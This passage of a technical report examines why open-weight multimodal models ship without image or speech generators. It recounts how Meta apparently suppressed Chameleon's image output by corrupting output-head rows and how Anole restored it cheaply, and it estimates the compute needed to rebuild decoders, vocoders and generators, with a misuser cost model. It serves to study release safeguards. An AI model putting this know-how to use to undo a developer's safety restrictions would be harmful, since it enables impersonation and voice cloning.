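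The known details of Gemma 4's architecture also show no sign of a missing part. An and colleagues describe the 31-billion-parameter model as mixing continuous image vectors with text tokens. Such vectors give the backbone no image codes to predict, though Google could still have privately trained a diffusion head for it. On the available evidence, Google chose not to make Gemma 4 one of its image-producing model families. Its reasons are unknown, but could include safety, commercial interests or a wish to keep the models small.

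The same caution applies to many other models. The survey also lists Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5V-Turbo as accepting images and video and answering only in text, as is usual for large open-weight multimodal models.

Muse Glimmer is a more recent case. Meta released it on 10 August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. It is meant for software agents that run on a user's own computer. Meta's model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists text and images as inputs and text as output. The model can also interpret video, frame by frame and without the soundtrack.

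The compressed release consists of four files:

- two alternative versions of the text model, of 16.8 and 19.7 GB
- a vision encoder of 1.4 GB, which users need only for image input
- a "drafter" of 1.6 GB, which is optional and speeds up writing

The drafter is a diffusion model that generates text. It proposes blocks of 16 tokens at a time, and the main model checks them. Hugging Face describes the same components in the full-precision version: an encoder of about 2 billion parameters, a text decoder of 28 billion and the drafter, none of which generates images or sound.

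The vocabulary is also evidence against a hidden image generator like Chameleon's. Meta lists 202,048 tokens, of which 200,000 are ordinary text tokens and 2,048 are special tokens. Chameleon needed 8,192 codes for images alone. Meta could have deleted image rows before the release, as Xu and colleagues did with Apertus 1.5. But the published vision encoder passes continuous vectors to the text decoder and does not convert images to codes, so such rows probably never existed.

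Muse Glimmer does not appear to have lost a generator when Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, a larger model that it was trained to imitate. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it accepted images and voice but answered only in text, so Glimmer had no image or speech output to inherit. The input that Glimmer lacks is voice. Meta may have experimented with generators for either model, but nothing in the published description suggests it.

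Size alone would be a sufficient reason to leave out a generator, which a coding assistant rarely needs. Meta designed the smaller version to fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and with the vision encoder and the drafter it already takes up about 20 GB. A generation branch the size of BAGEL's, which has 7 billion parameters, would add roughly 4 GB at the compression Meta used for the text model, leaving no room to spare. Meta does not mention this trade-off.

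### Emu3.5 and LongCat-Next

Two recent models that generate images and text from the same backbone came with everything needed to produce images. If developers were inclined to withhold image output, one might expect them to do so with models of this kind.

Emu3.5, a 34.1-billion-parameter model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, appeared in October 2025. The academy published both the backbone, which composes a picture, and the decoder, which renders it. Xu and colleagues used the public decoder to reconstruct pictures in their tokenizer comparison. An and colleagues list Emu3.5 as producing text, images and video, but that entry alone doesn't show that the generator was released. Their survey records what a model can do, and it also credits Chameleon with image output, which was left out of Chameleon's release.

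Meituan's LongCat-Next, from 2026, also came with its generators. In the paper, *LongCat-Next*, the developers announce the release of the model and its tokenizers, by which they mean both the encoders and the decoders. The example code in the model card, also titled *LongCat-Next*, has one function that turns image codes into picture files and another that turns audio codes into sound files. The software loads both decoders from the downloaded weights when it needs them.

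To request a picture, the user ends the prompt with a marker that opens an image. In the recommended settings, the model then fills a 37-by-37 grid with eight codes per position, or 10,952 codes per picture. The developers claim that the results compete with those of Flux-dev, a well-known image generator, especially when a picture contains lettering. Weakness alone therefore does not explain why they withheld their own image generator.

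The audio side is more sensitive because LongCat-Next can clone voices. In two of the card's examples, the model is told to copy the voice in a supplied recording, once to answer a spoken question and once to read out a given sentence. Meituan released all this under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use. In the card, Meituan asks developers to assess safety before they use the model in sensitive settings and makes users responsible for complying with the law. For most individuals, the licence is less of an obstacle than the hardware requirement of at least three graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each.

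Meituan could hardly have prevented the cloning by removing the audio encoder, since the model needs it to understand speech. The developer of a plain text-to-speech model, however, can publish the speech generator with a few ready-made voices and withhold the encoder that would let users add new ones.

### Why developers leave a generator out

Meta cited unfinished work for Llama 3, and Xu and colleagues cited lack of use for the output rows they removed from Apertus 1.5. No other reasons are on record for these cases, and safety is a stated reason only for Chameleon.

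Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer includes a safety assessment that covers harmful content, the risks of autonomous agents, privacy, and the potential for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The assessment does not mention removing an image or speech generator to prevent misuse, though it would have been the natural place to do so. This is weak evidence that Meta did not remove one for that reason, since a company may prefer not to advertise what it keeps private.

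That reticence limits what we can conclude from so few cases. A release whose generator was quietly removed looks just like one that never had a generator, so the known examples are the ones developers chose to talk about. A count of stated reasons may also differ a good deal from a count of real ones. Still, developers who withhold a generator for safety have an incentive to announce it, because it makes them look responsible. If the practice were common, more such announcements should have turned up.

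How easily a part could be removed seems to have had little influence on what developers released. Alibaba could have dropped the Talker from all three Qwen3-Omni models, but published it in the main one. ByteDance could also have removed BAGEL's generation branch, but released the model with it. Chameleon, the prominent model with disabled image output, has a shared backbone. Most of these developers seem to have wanted people to use the generators they had built.

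Developers who want to keep a generator to themselves can more simply keep the entire model on their own servers and publish a different one, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. Google can block prompts, monitor use and charge for images on its own service, and nobody can find Gemini's generator in Gemma's weights. Removing a generator matters mainly when a developer wants to publish the same model that contains it, which seems to have been uncommon so far.

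## What happened when Meta released Chameleon with image generation disabled?

Meta's research division, FAIR, presented Chameleon in a May 2024 paper. Its abstract, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Chameleon* documentation, describes a single model that can understand and generate text and images in any order. Human judges rated its long answers on tasks that mixed text and images as good as or better than those of Gemini Pro and GPT-4V, which were much larger. A month later, Meta released the model without image generation.

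### The release of June 2024

Meta announced the release on 18 June 2024 in *Sharing new research, models, and datasets from Meta FAIR*. It offered "key components" of two safety-tuned Chameleon models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (the model card lists the larger one at 30 billion). The models accept text and images but output only text, and Meta said it was not releasing "the Chameleon image generation model" at that time. Meta gave no explicit reason, but safety was evidently at least part of the motive. The statement comes directly after an acknowledgement that risks remained, and Meta then said it hoped researchers would use the released models to design new detection and mitigation strategies.

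The announcement describes Chameleon as a single unified architecture, and the same backbone generates both its text and its images. Meta therefore could not release a text backbone and withhold a separate image backbone, although the phrase "image generation model" suggests a separate network that stayed at Meta. To disable image generation, Meta could have left out the pixel decoder, removed or corrupted the output head's rows for image codes, or retrained the backbone. The announcement does not explain which it did. A shorter post for general readers, Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, omitted the restriction and described Chameleon as able to output any combination of text and images.

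Meta also restricted image output by contract. The *Chameleon Research License* (2024) lets people modify the models and share the results, but only for noncommercial research. It forbids them to circumvent safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta", and Meta's acceptable use policy repeats this ban. The word "disabled" fits suppression better than withholding, since nobody can enable a part that is missing from the files. But the clause does not mention images, so it is weak evidence of what Meta did to the weights.

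Anyone who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model, but Meta has few ways of detecting a breach. People must accept the terms and share their contact details to download the model from Hugging Face. The smaller model was still available on Meta's *chameleon-7b* page in June 2026. The page showed 250,049 downloads over the previous month, which may include repeat downloads by the same person.

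### Anole

A few weeks after the release, the Generative AI Research Lab published a version that could generate images again. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, reasoned that Chameleon had been trained on both images and text from the start, so it should in theory still be able to produce both. They left the backbone unchanged and trained only the part of the output head that scores image codes.

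The group trained fewer than 40 million parameters on 5,859 images from the art section of LAION-5B, a public collection of pictures and captions. Training took about 30 minutes on eight A100s, a common data-centre graphics processor. That is about four GPU-hours, which would cost about eight dollars if an A100 rents for two dollars an hour.

The model's dimensions allow a check on the parameter count. Chameleon has 8,192 image codes, and Hugging Face's documentation gives its backbone a width of 4,096, so each row of the output head contains 4,096 weights:

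8,192 × 4,096 = 33,554,432

This figure is consistent with the claim that fewer than 40 million parameters were trained, and is about half a percent of the model's 7 billion parameters. If the claim is right, at most 6.4 million other parameters were trained, which matters for whether Meta released the decoder.

*Visual Generation Tuning* (2025) lists more than 1.4 billion training examples for Chameleon's original training, roughly 240,000 times the 5,859 images used for Anole. Anole needed far fewer because the rows only had to learn which of the backbone's output vectors go with which image code, not what objects look like or where to place them. The images also contain many examples of each code. At 1,024 codes per image, they hold about 6 million in total, so each of the 8,192 possible codes is the right answer more than 700 times on average in one pass through the data.

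Chern and colleagues say that the change did not harm Chameleon's handling of text or its understanding of images. They report no benchmark results, but the claim is plausible because they did not alter the rows that score text, and Hugging Face's documentation shows that Chameleon, like Apertus 1.5, has separate tables for input vectors and output scores. For the same reason, Meta could have damaged the output rows without harming image input.

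The group published Anole's weights, training code and data. The weights are under Chameleon's licence, which on its face prohibits this kind of restoration. The paper does not discuss the ban, and it thanks Meta's Chameleon team for releasing the model. Whatever its legal force, the clause did not deter researchers who published under their own names, and it seems even less likely to deter someone who wants to misuse the model anonymously.

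### Did Meta release the pixel decoder?

Anole needed a detokenizer to turn its image tokens into pixels, and accounts of whether Meta supplied one conflict.

In the Hugging Face thread *Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?*, a user called kowaides asked how to test the tokenizer's reconstructions. Someone replied that Meta had not released the decoder and that another lab had trained one. Hugging Face's documentation also describes the image generation module as not yet released. The thread and the documentation both concern the version Hugging Face converted for its own software library, which may contain less than Meta's original download.

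The original download, however, seems to have included the image decoder. A user uploaded what appears to be a copy of the download to Hugging Face as *meta-chameleon-7b*, and its tokenizer folder contains a 281 MB file of image-tokenizer weights. The file listing does not show which parts of the tokenizer are inside, so this inference rests on the file's size. Based on the layer sizes in Hugging Face's documentation, and assuming the usual layout for this kind of tokenizer, the encoder should have about 27 million parameters and the codebook about 2 million. At four bytes per parameter, they would take up only about 117 MB. A matching decoder would add about 39 million parameters and bring the total to about 275 MB, close to the actual size.

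The code fits this reading. A lightly edited copy of Meta's tokenizer program, *image tokenizer* on Hugging Face, includes a function that looks up image tokens in the codebook, runs the decoder and returns a picture. The only edit marked at that function concerns the picture's dimensions, which suggests that the function came from Meta.

Meta almost certainly shipped a working decoder, although it has not confirmed this in the announcement or licence. The size of the decoder file cannot rule out damaged weights, but they are unlikely because Anole produced recognisable images and Chern and colleagues do not report training a decoder. They also could not have trained a new one of this size within their parameter count, since the image rows left room for only 6.4 million more parameters.

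### The damaged rows in the output head

*Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a 2025 article for the Blogposts of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, gave a fuller account of how Meta had blocked image output. The writers, anonymous for peer review, describe Anole as their own model, so the article comes from the same team and is not an independent check.

They had noticed that the released Chameleon could describe pictures well, which suggested that the image encoder and backbone worked and the fault lay in the output head. In a heat map of the head's weights, the rows for image codes looked plainly abnormal, "as if noise has been added". The abnormality disappeared after they trained those rows.

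Noise of this kind would disable image generation without affecting anything else. If wₖ is the original row for image code k and nₖ is the noise, the score for that code becomes

(wₖ + nₖ)·h = wₖ·h + nₖ·h

The first term is the backbone's estimate of how well the code fits the picture so far, and the second is arbitrary. If the second term is large enough, the order of the 8,192 scores and the resulting picture both become close to random, even though the vector h is unchanged.

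The article calls the pattern a numerical anomaly and does not claim that Meta added noise on purpose. Deliberate alteration is a further inference from the pattern. Meta's announcement and licence do not mention it, and neither does the description of Meta's code repository, as copied by Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon* page. An innocent explanation would be that the rows changed while Meta tuned the model to write only text. In standard training, when code k is never the right answer, the gradient for its row is

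∂L/∂wₖ = p(k)·h

where L is the training loss and p(k) is the probability the model gives to the code. Each step pushes the row away from h, by less and less as p(k) approaches zero. The rows for all image codes would then drift in broadly similar directions. It is hard to see how this would produce a pattern that looks like random noise, so deliberate alteration is the more likely explanation. But the published evidence is a heat map, and only Meta can compare the released rows with the originals.

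If the inference is right, Meta suppressed image output but released the weights that produce it, whatever its announcement suggested. Other developers also added blocks. The history of *llama : add support for Chameleon* lists a change that suppresses image tokens in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. This block is not part of Meta's release and affects only people who run Chameleon with llama.cpp.

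### Where the ability had stayed

The follow-up experiments in the 2025 article give better evidence than Anole alone that the backbone had kept its ability to compose pictures. In one, the team trained the released Chameleon's image rows on just four pictures, all of human faces, and the resulting model could generate camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. It could not have learned what a camel looks like from four portraits, so that knowledge must already have been in the weights.

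The four pictures contain 4,096 codes, so at least half of the 8,192 image codes never appeared as a correct answer. Either the model drew its camels with the codes it had seen in faces, or some of the original information survived under the noise in the other rows. The article does not establish which. In either case, the backbone supplied the composition. The team judged the results by eye and reported no score for this experiment.

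Adding data had little effect. The team expanded the training set from about 6,000 images to 30,000 high-quality ones and saw no noticeable improvement. They then added 100,000 pictures from JourneyDB, a collection made with the commercial image generator Midjourney. Faces became more detailed and waterfalls had better shapes, but the model still missed parts of its instructions. It did not improve noticeably even on subjects taken from the JourneyDB images it had trained on.

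This is expected if the rows only read out what the backbone has computed. A row can give more or less weight to information in h, but it cannot use information that h lacks. If the backbone's representation of a person holding a guitar is too poor, training the output head will not fix the picture. Once the rows read h well enough, more examples add little. The team also concluded that training the head brings out an existing ability but cannot easily teach new concepts.

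The training loss gives a rough idea of how much image knowledge the backbone retained. The article reports a loss of about 5 when only the head was trained. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right code, so a model that gave all 8,192 codes equal probability would have a loss of ln 8,192, or about 9. A loss of 5 corresponds to equal probability across e⁵, or about 148, codes. Some of that improvement comes from learning which codes are common, and the figure is for training images, not new ones. But the improvement is large, and the pictures show that the model had learned more than code frequencies.

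The method that trained the fewest parameters worked best for restoring image generation at this stage because it left the backbone unchanged. When the team trained all the parameters of the released Chameleon on the same small dataset, the model produced only striped images. Later attempts to train all of Anole's parameters with the standard objective reduced the loss to about 0.005, but the images became chaotic. The model had learned its training data almost perfectly but lost its general ability to generate images.

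The same restoration worked on the larger Chameleon. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, the larger restored model scored roughly 10 percent higher than the smaller one. The team also saw richer details and more of the elements named in the prompts. The larger backbone had apparently retained a better ability to generate images, and disabling that ability in the output head did no more to prevent its restoration than in the smaller model.

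Meta might have suppressed image generation more thoroughly by retraining Chameleon, but in an experiment with Anole, retraining also damaged image understanding, which Meta wanted to keep. After the team trained Anole on text alone, the model could still handle text but lost its multimodal skills. Training on a mix of plain text and text-to-image examples preserved image generation and image understanding, though the model could no longer alternate between text and pictures in one answer. The team does not report trying to restore the lost skills, so they may have survived in the weights, as Chameleon's image generation did.

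### How good and how safe were the restored images?

Chern and colleagues evaluated Anole qualitatively, so the evidence that it works is mostly a selection of pictures, such as a dinosaur in Times Square and a coffee cup beside a croissant. They say that the images closely follow the instructions, but also list more precise instruction-following as a goal for future work. The 2025 article is less favourable, describing a city street at night without the requested pedestrians and a portrait without the requested guitar. Models with too little training often produced pictures with a horizontal break, including one with a dinosaur above the break and a similar one below it.

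A numerical comparison with Meta's private version is available only for a later model. The team trained all the parameters of this 7-billion-parameter model with a modified objective, and it scored just over 0.39 on GenEval. *Visual Generation Tuning* gives 0.39 for Meta's original Chameleon of the same size. The similar scores suggest that outsiders eventually recovered roughly the original performance on this test, but they do not show that the four-GPU-hour version had done so. GenEval measures whether the right objects are present, but is a weak guide to how convincing a picture looks.

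That original level was not high. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a freely downloadable image generator with only 0.9 billion parameters, scored 0.43 in the same comparison. Someone who wanted to make images without a company's supervision already had a smaller and slightly better tool in 2024. Anole added the ability to combine text and pictures in one answer, such as an illustrated recipe, which is useful but doesn't obviously help misuse. The case is therefore stronger evidence that Meta's suppression method was weak than that its failure caused harm.

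Chern and colleagues warn that they did not align the restored image output for safety, and they ask users to report worrying behaviour. Meta had safety-tuned the models it released for use with text output, but nobody has shown that this tuning carries over to pictures. According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, Meta doubled the share of pictures with faces in the tokenizer's training data to improve the generation of human faces. This makes the safety gap more relevant, because faces are particularly important for impersonation and for sexual images of real people. The published tests of Anole do not measure how readily it produces either.

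## How hard is it to rebuild a withheld decoder, vocoder or diffusion head?

Researchers who added image or speech output to open models that lacked it provide the best evidence of how much data and compute an outsider needs to replace a withheld part to a given quality. They were not trying to defeat a safeguard, and they published their data, hardware and results. Compute is easiest to compare in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). On current hardware, a decoder or vocoder takes up to about a hundred GPU-hours and no labelled data. A generator that follows prompts takes from about sixty to several thousand GPU-hours.

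### Decoders and vocoders

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, took three public image encoders and trained new decoders for them. The encoders' developers had built them to recognise images, and many researchers assumed that their vectors had lost too much detail to rebuild a picture. Zheng and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and made 16 passes through ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. If E is the encoder, D the decoder and x̂ = D(E(x)) the reconstruction of an image x, then the decoder learns by reducing

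L(x) = ω₁·LPIPS(x̂, x) + L1(x̂, x) + ω₂·GAN(x̂)

L1 is the pixel difference between the original picture and the reconstruction, and LPIPS is the difference between their features in a vision network. The GAN term penalises anything that helps another network detect that the reconstruction is artificial. The weights ω set how much each term counts. As with a discrete tokenizer's decoder, the training needs no captions or labels.

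The reconstructions were better than those of SD-VAE, an autoencoder that many image generators use. SD-VAE has an rFID of 0.62 (lower is better), while the new decoders reached 0.53 with the encoder SigLIP2, 0.49 with DINOv2 and 0.16 with MAE. This supports Meituan's finding with LongCat-Next that an encoder trained for meaning still passes on much of the original image.

Sixteen passes amount to about 20 million images, and the largest decoder needs 107 billion operations per image. Training takes roughly three times as many, for a total of about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An A100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would take about 15 hours. The networks that score the reconstructions might double or triple that time, so a fair estimate is a few tens of GPU-hours.

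Rebuilding the decoder takes few resources because someone else has already trained the encoder. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) lists a training set of 142 million images for DINOv2 and one of 4 billion for SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2. A developer that publishes an encoder of this kind but withholds the decoder has released the part that takes more resources to train.

Sound decoders take a similar amount of computing to train. *PoDAR* (2026) reports training an audio codec, including its encoder, in about one day on four H200 processors, or 96 GPU-hours. *Llasa+* (2025) describes a streaming speech codec that its developers trained on public audiobook recordings with eight RTX 4090s, which are graphics cards for gaming computers.

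Vocoders are small networks. *BigVGAN* (2022) has versions with 14 and 112 million parameters, and *Vocos* (2023) has one with 13.5 million. Training the largest vocoder in *Deep Voice 2* (2017) took 108 hours on eight Titan X cards, or 864 GPU-hours. The same work would probably take less than a hundred GPU-hours on an A100, which is much faster. A newer vocoder, from *Learning Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (2025), matches or beats BigVGAN with under 3 percent of its trainable parameters and a tenth of its computation. Few outsiders would have to train a vocoder, since good ones are free to download.

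A new decoder restores only the rendering step. This can recover much of the image output of a model like Chameleon, but not that of Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4, because neither has a known part that composes pictures. A decoder fitted to their encoders could reproduce a photograph but could not create one from a description.

### Why following a prompt costs more

A decoder's input almost determines the right output. The encoder's vectors for a photograph of a dog record where the dog is, which way it faces and roughly what colour it is, so training can compare every pixel the decoder produces with the original photograph. A generator has to learn the whole distribution p(x | c) of images x that suit a prompt c, because a prompt such as "a dog on a beach" fits many different pictures. Training it takes pictures with descriptions, and enough of them to cover what people ask for.

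*BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training such a generator. A generator trained to minimise the squared distance to the correct image's features does best by predicting the average for all suitable images, so it produces almost the same picture every time for a given prompt. Flow matching, the denoising method described earlier, lets the generator produce varied pictures but requires additional trained parameters.

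In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the decoders that rendered images needed 16 passes through ImageNet, while the image generators trained on the same encoders' vectors usually had 80. Even so, those generators only had to produce pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories and could not follow a written prompt.

The standard generator design also failed on these vectors. Its larger version scored 23.08 on FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images lies from real ones, compared with 7.13 on SD-VAE's latents (lower is better). Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network's width, the number of values it carries for each token. If the width d is smaller than the length n of the encoder's vectors, some error always remains. In the simplest case, with a single training image, the average loss cannot fall below

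(n − d) / n

A network of width 384 working on vectors of length 768 cannot get its loss below one half. Widening part of the network, along with other changes, lowered FID to 1.51. An outsider who has to generate in an unfamiliar representation may therefore have to solve a design problem as well as pay for compute. These solutions are now public, so others don't have to repeat the research.

### Image generators for frozen models

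An outsider can avoid much of the training by connecting a released model to a public image generator. In *Transfer between Modalities with MetaQueries*, Pan, Shukla and colleagues (2025) did this with multimodal models that could only answer in text. They kept the model frozen and fed it the prompt along with 256 learned vectors, called queries. The model's outputs for these queries contain information about the requested picture, which a connector network converts into a form that can guide a diffusion model.

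The largest version, MetaQuery-XL, combines Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with the 1.6-billion-parameter image generator Sana. Pan and colleagues trained the queries, the connector and the diffusion model for eight epochs on 25 million public image-caption pairs. The model scored 0.80 on GenEval, about twice Chameleon's 0.39, although they had the test prompts rewritten first, which tends to raise scores. By a rough calculation, training took 5,000 to 10,000 A100-hours, including the passes through the frozen backbone. That would cost $10,000 to $20,000 at $2 an hour.

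A variant that took less compute to train shows how much of the ability came from parts that were already public. Pan and colleagues froze a small language model and a small version of Sana, and trained only the connector and 64 queries. This setup scored 0.56 on GenEval, compared with 0.35 when random queries replaced the learned ones.

The frozen backbone interprets the prompt and also supplies knowledge. When asked for the national flag of the country where Yellowstone National Park is located, the combined model generated the flag of the United States. An outsider can therefore add a generator that uses a released model's knowledge, even if the developer never trained that model to make images. The difficulty of building a generator matters as much for models like Gemma 4 as for models whose developers removed a part before release.

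BLIP3-o has a similar structure. Chen and colleagues also froze Qwen2.5-VL and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter diffusion transformer to produce image features, which a second diffusion network turns into pixels. They trained the larger model on about 25 million public images and 30 million proprietary ones, and it scored 0.84 on GenEval. The smaller model, which has a 3-billion-parameter backbone and was trained only on public data, scored 0.81, so the proprietary images were not essential.

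The captions took little human effort because Qwen2.5-VL wrote the detailed ones. A model that describes pictures well can label the training data for its own missing generator, and a model released without image output still has this ability.

After this first stage, the model was still poor at human gestures, landmarks, lettering and some common objects. Chen and colleagues tuned it on about 60,000 further examples, most of them made with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and report that many faults quickly diminished. Some of the gain on GenEval may come from this targeting, since the test consists largely of common objects. But human judges also preferred the larger model's pictures to those of Janus-Pro on about 1,000 prompts from a different benchmark. An outsider can therefore use a commercial generator's output to improve a model without access to the generator's weights.

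A withheld Mixture-of-Transformers branch is harder to replace with another of the same design. Pan and colleagues describe LMFusion, whose developers trained a parallel set of image weights beside a frozen language model. Someone giving BAGEL a new generation branch would have to do much the same. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, LMFusion's images were about as realistic as Transfusion's, with FID scores of 8.20 and 8.70. They object that this design requires new image weights for every backbone and cannot use an existing image generator. Both drawbacks help a developer who wants to withhold the branch, but only against someone rebuilding the same design. An outsider who only wants good pictures can attach an ordinary diffusion model with learned queries.

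### Speech for models that only write

Two months after Meta published Llama 3.1 without the speech generator it had built, *LLaMA-Omni* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added speech output to the 8-billion-parameter version. The system uses a 425-million-parameter speech decoder, which converts the language model's internal vectors into speech tokens, and a downloaded vocoder. The training data consisted of 200,000 spoken questions and answers, including 1,058 hours of spoken answers. Public text-to-speech programs generated all the speech. Training the model to both understand and produce speech took about 65 hours on four L40 processors, or 260 GPU-hours.

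LLaMA-Omni's voice scored 3.93 out of 5 on an automatic measure of naturalness, but it was not very accurate. When a speech recogniser transcribed its answers, 10.8 percent of the words differed from the intended text, compared with 3.8 and 6.8 percent for two other language models that used Orca, an industrial text-to-speech program, to speak their answers. When the voice had to start within about 0.4 seconds, however, five listeners judged LLaMA-Omni more helpful and more natural than either alternative, though on only 20 questions. The built-in generator was mainly useful for speed, which matters for a live phone scam but hardly at all for a fake recording.

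In *LLaMA-Omni 2*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the speech decoder with a small language model that writes speech tokens one after another. They reused the tokenizer, flow-matching network and vocoder from CosyVoice 2. They trained on 200,000 synthetic dialogues, using four L40s for all but the largest model, and their models outperformed GLM-4-Voice, which was trained on millions of hours of speech. The tests mostly measure whether the spoken answers are correct and helpful, so much of the advantage comes from the Qwen2.5 backbones. The results still show that an outsider can add usable speech with a tiny fraction of the data that a jointly trained model needs.

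Other projects also reused existing components. *Stream-Omni* (2025) describes another voice for Llama 3.1, trained on eight H800s with CosyVoice's tokenizer and decoder. *SLAM-Omni* (2024) describes a much smaller spoken assistant, with a backbone of half a billion parameters. *OmniVoice* (2026) describes a standalone text-to-speech model that can copy a voice from a short sample. Its developers started from a public language model with 0.6 billion parameters and trained one version on Chinese and English and another on 581,000 hours of speech in more than 600 languages.

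| What the developers trained | Source | GPU-hours | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken assistant, 0.5 billion parameters | *SLAM-Omni* | 60 | A100 |
| Audio codec | *PoDAR* | 96 | H200 |
| Text-to-speech, two languages | *OmniVoice* | 255 | H800 |
| Speech input and output for Llama 3.1 8B | Fang and colleagues | 260 | L40 |
| Speech generator that uses the codec's latents | *PoDAR* | 672 | H200 |
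| Text-to-speech, over 600 languages | *OmniVoice* | 1,855 | H800 |

An H200 or H800 does much more work per hour than an L40, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. Each figure also covers only one successful run. The training runs reported in *PoDAR* took 4,608 GPU-hours in total, and its developers estimate that the whole project, including failed attempts, took under 10,000. Someone who follows a published recipe avoids most of that extra computation.

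### A simple measure of protection

Rebuild cost alone does not determine how much a developer gains by withholding a part, because a misuser will take the cheapest route to the output. Let

- B be the cost of rebuilding the withheld part,
- S be the cost of undoing suppression, if the developer suppressed the output instead,
- A be the cost of an equally good public substitute.

Then

cost to a misuser after withholding = min(B, A)

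cost to a misuser after suppression = min(S, A)

The difference between the two is what a developer gains by withholding. If a public substitute costs less than both B and S, the difference is zero.

Suppose a company publishes a voice assistant that speaks better than any public model. If it withheld the speech generator and the codec, an outsider would need 672 + 96 = 768 GPU-hours to replace them, going by the figures in *PoDAR*. The company could instead suppress speech by damaging the output rows. Nobody has published how much compute it takes to undo this in a speech model, so this estimate uses the 4 GPU-hours that were enough to restore Chameleon's image output. In either case, a misuser could instead train an independent model, since there would be no equally good one to download. That might take 1,855 GPU-hours, the figure for the multilingual OmniVoice. A misuser who chose the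 route needing the least compute would therefore need 768 GPU-hours if the company withheld the components and 4 if it suppressed speech.

Suppose another developer publishes an equally good speech model a year later, and setting it up takes one GPU-hour. Both minimums fall to 1, so the company's choice between withholding and suppression no longer matters to the misuser, although B and S have not changed.

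The example is rough because its figures are for different levels of quality. The 4 GPU-hours for Chameleon restored mediocre pictures, and nobody knows whether 768 GPU-hours would reproduce the company's voice or only a passable one. B, S and A should all refer to the same quality, namely the one a given misuse requires, and B may be infinite if outsiders lack the data to reach it. A cloned voice on a poor phone line may need to be only fairly good, which makes a public substitute easier to find.

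Even 768 GPU-hours would cost only about 1,500 dollars at two dollars an hour, which would deter a casual prankster but not an organised fraud ring. Only one person has to pay this, because once someone publishes a working replacement, everyone else can download it. Chern and colleagues published their restored version of Chameleon, and Chen and colleagues released BLIP3-o with its training data. Many people don't need their own graphics processor either, because Replicate runs LLaMA-Omni on its servers for about 1.2 cents a time, according to its *ictnlp / llama-omni* page.

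### When withholding protects most

Withholding is most effective when the missing part is better than any public generator and closely matched to representations that the developer keeps private. The first condition keeps A high, and the second keeps B high because outsiders cannot produce training pairs with a public encoder or plug in an existing network. A strong Mixture-of-Transformers branch with a private autoencoder would come closest to meeting both conditions. For a vocoder that takes standard spectrograms, A and B are both close to zero.

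A part that meets only one condition is much less protected. An ordinary image generator that uses an unusual private format is hard to rebuild, but nobody needs to rebuild it while better ones are free. An excellent decoder for a public encoder is unmatched at first, but others can train a competing one in a few days.

Public generators can now do much of what a misuser might want. For example, Fang and colleagues used the public CosyVoice 2 to clone the voices in LLaMA-Omni 2's training data. Withholding a similar cloning function in 2026 does little to keep voice cloning from misusers, unless the withheld version is clearly more convincing or works where the public ones fail.

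Better public generators also reduce B, because outsiders use them to make training data and as starting points for replacements. Without public text-to-speech programs, Fang and colleagues would have had to record or collect the 1,058 hours of spoken answers for the first LLaMA-Omni. The protection can therefore shrink quickly from both sides. Within a year of Chameleon's release, Chen and colleagues published BLIP3-o, a smaller model trained only on public data. It scored about twice as high on GenEval as the model Meta had kept private.

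## What does separability cost in image quality and image understanding?

A developer has little reason to choose a separable design if it makes the model noticeably worse, and the cost depends on what the developer separates. A system that both interprets and generates images allows three kinds of separation:

- Separate weights: image generation has its own parameters, but the developer trains them together with the others, and the two sets exchange information while the model runs. BAGEL has this structure.
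- Separate training: the developer finishes one part before training the other. MetaQuery and BLIP3-o, whose developers attached a generator to a frozen language model, are examples.
- Separate models run in sequence: one complete model finishes its work and passes the result, such as a written instruction, to another.

A developer can withhold a capability as long as its weights are separate, even if they were trained together with the released weights from start to finish. The main drawback of keeping separate weights is that the model has more parameters and so needs more memory. If the parts are also trained separately, the part that is finished first cannot learn from the other task. When models run in sequence, the later one also lacks any information missing from the earlier one's output.

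Transfusion (2024) uses shared weights and joint training, while LMFusion (2024) separates both by training an image branch beside a frozen language model. Pan and colleagues found that the two designs produced about equally realistic images, but because the designs differ in both weights and training, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of separate weights on image quality.

### One small model, three layouts

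Wu and colleagues published the most direct test of separate weights in September 2026. They built the three layouts described in the first section from Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba language model: fully shared weights, a new branch for all visual tokens, and a new branch only for images the model is generating. The models work directly on pixels, so no pretrained image encoder or autoencoder could hide the effect of the layout.

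For the first two layouts, Wu and colleagues trained one model only to interpret images, one only to generate them, and one to do both. Training ran for 210,000 steps. A joint model trained on about 78 million examples of image understanding, 159 million pairs of captions and images, and 26.5 million examples of image editing. The single-task models trained on the same number of examples for their own task, so if a joint model generates worse images than a generation-only model, the reason can't be that it trained on fewer images.

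| Layout | Training | General understanding | Text in images | Visual and spatial detail | GenEval2 | DPG | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One task per model | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 79.1 | 7.05 |
| Shared weights | Both tasks | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 78.1 | 5.92 |
| Branch for all visual tokens | One task per model | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 82.1 | 7.72 |
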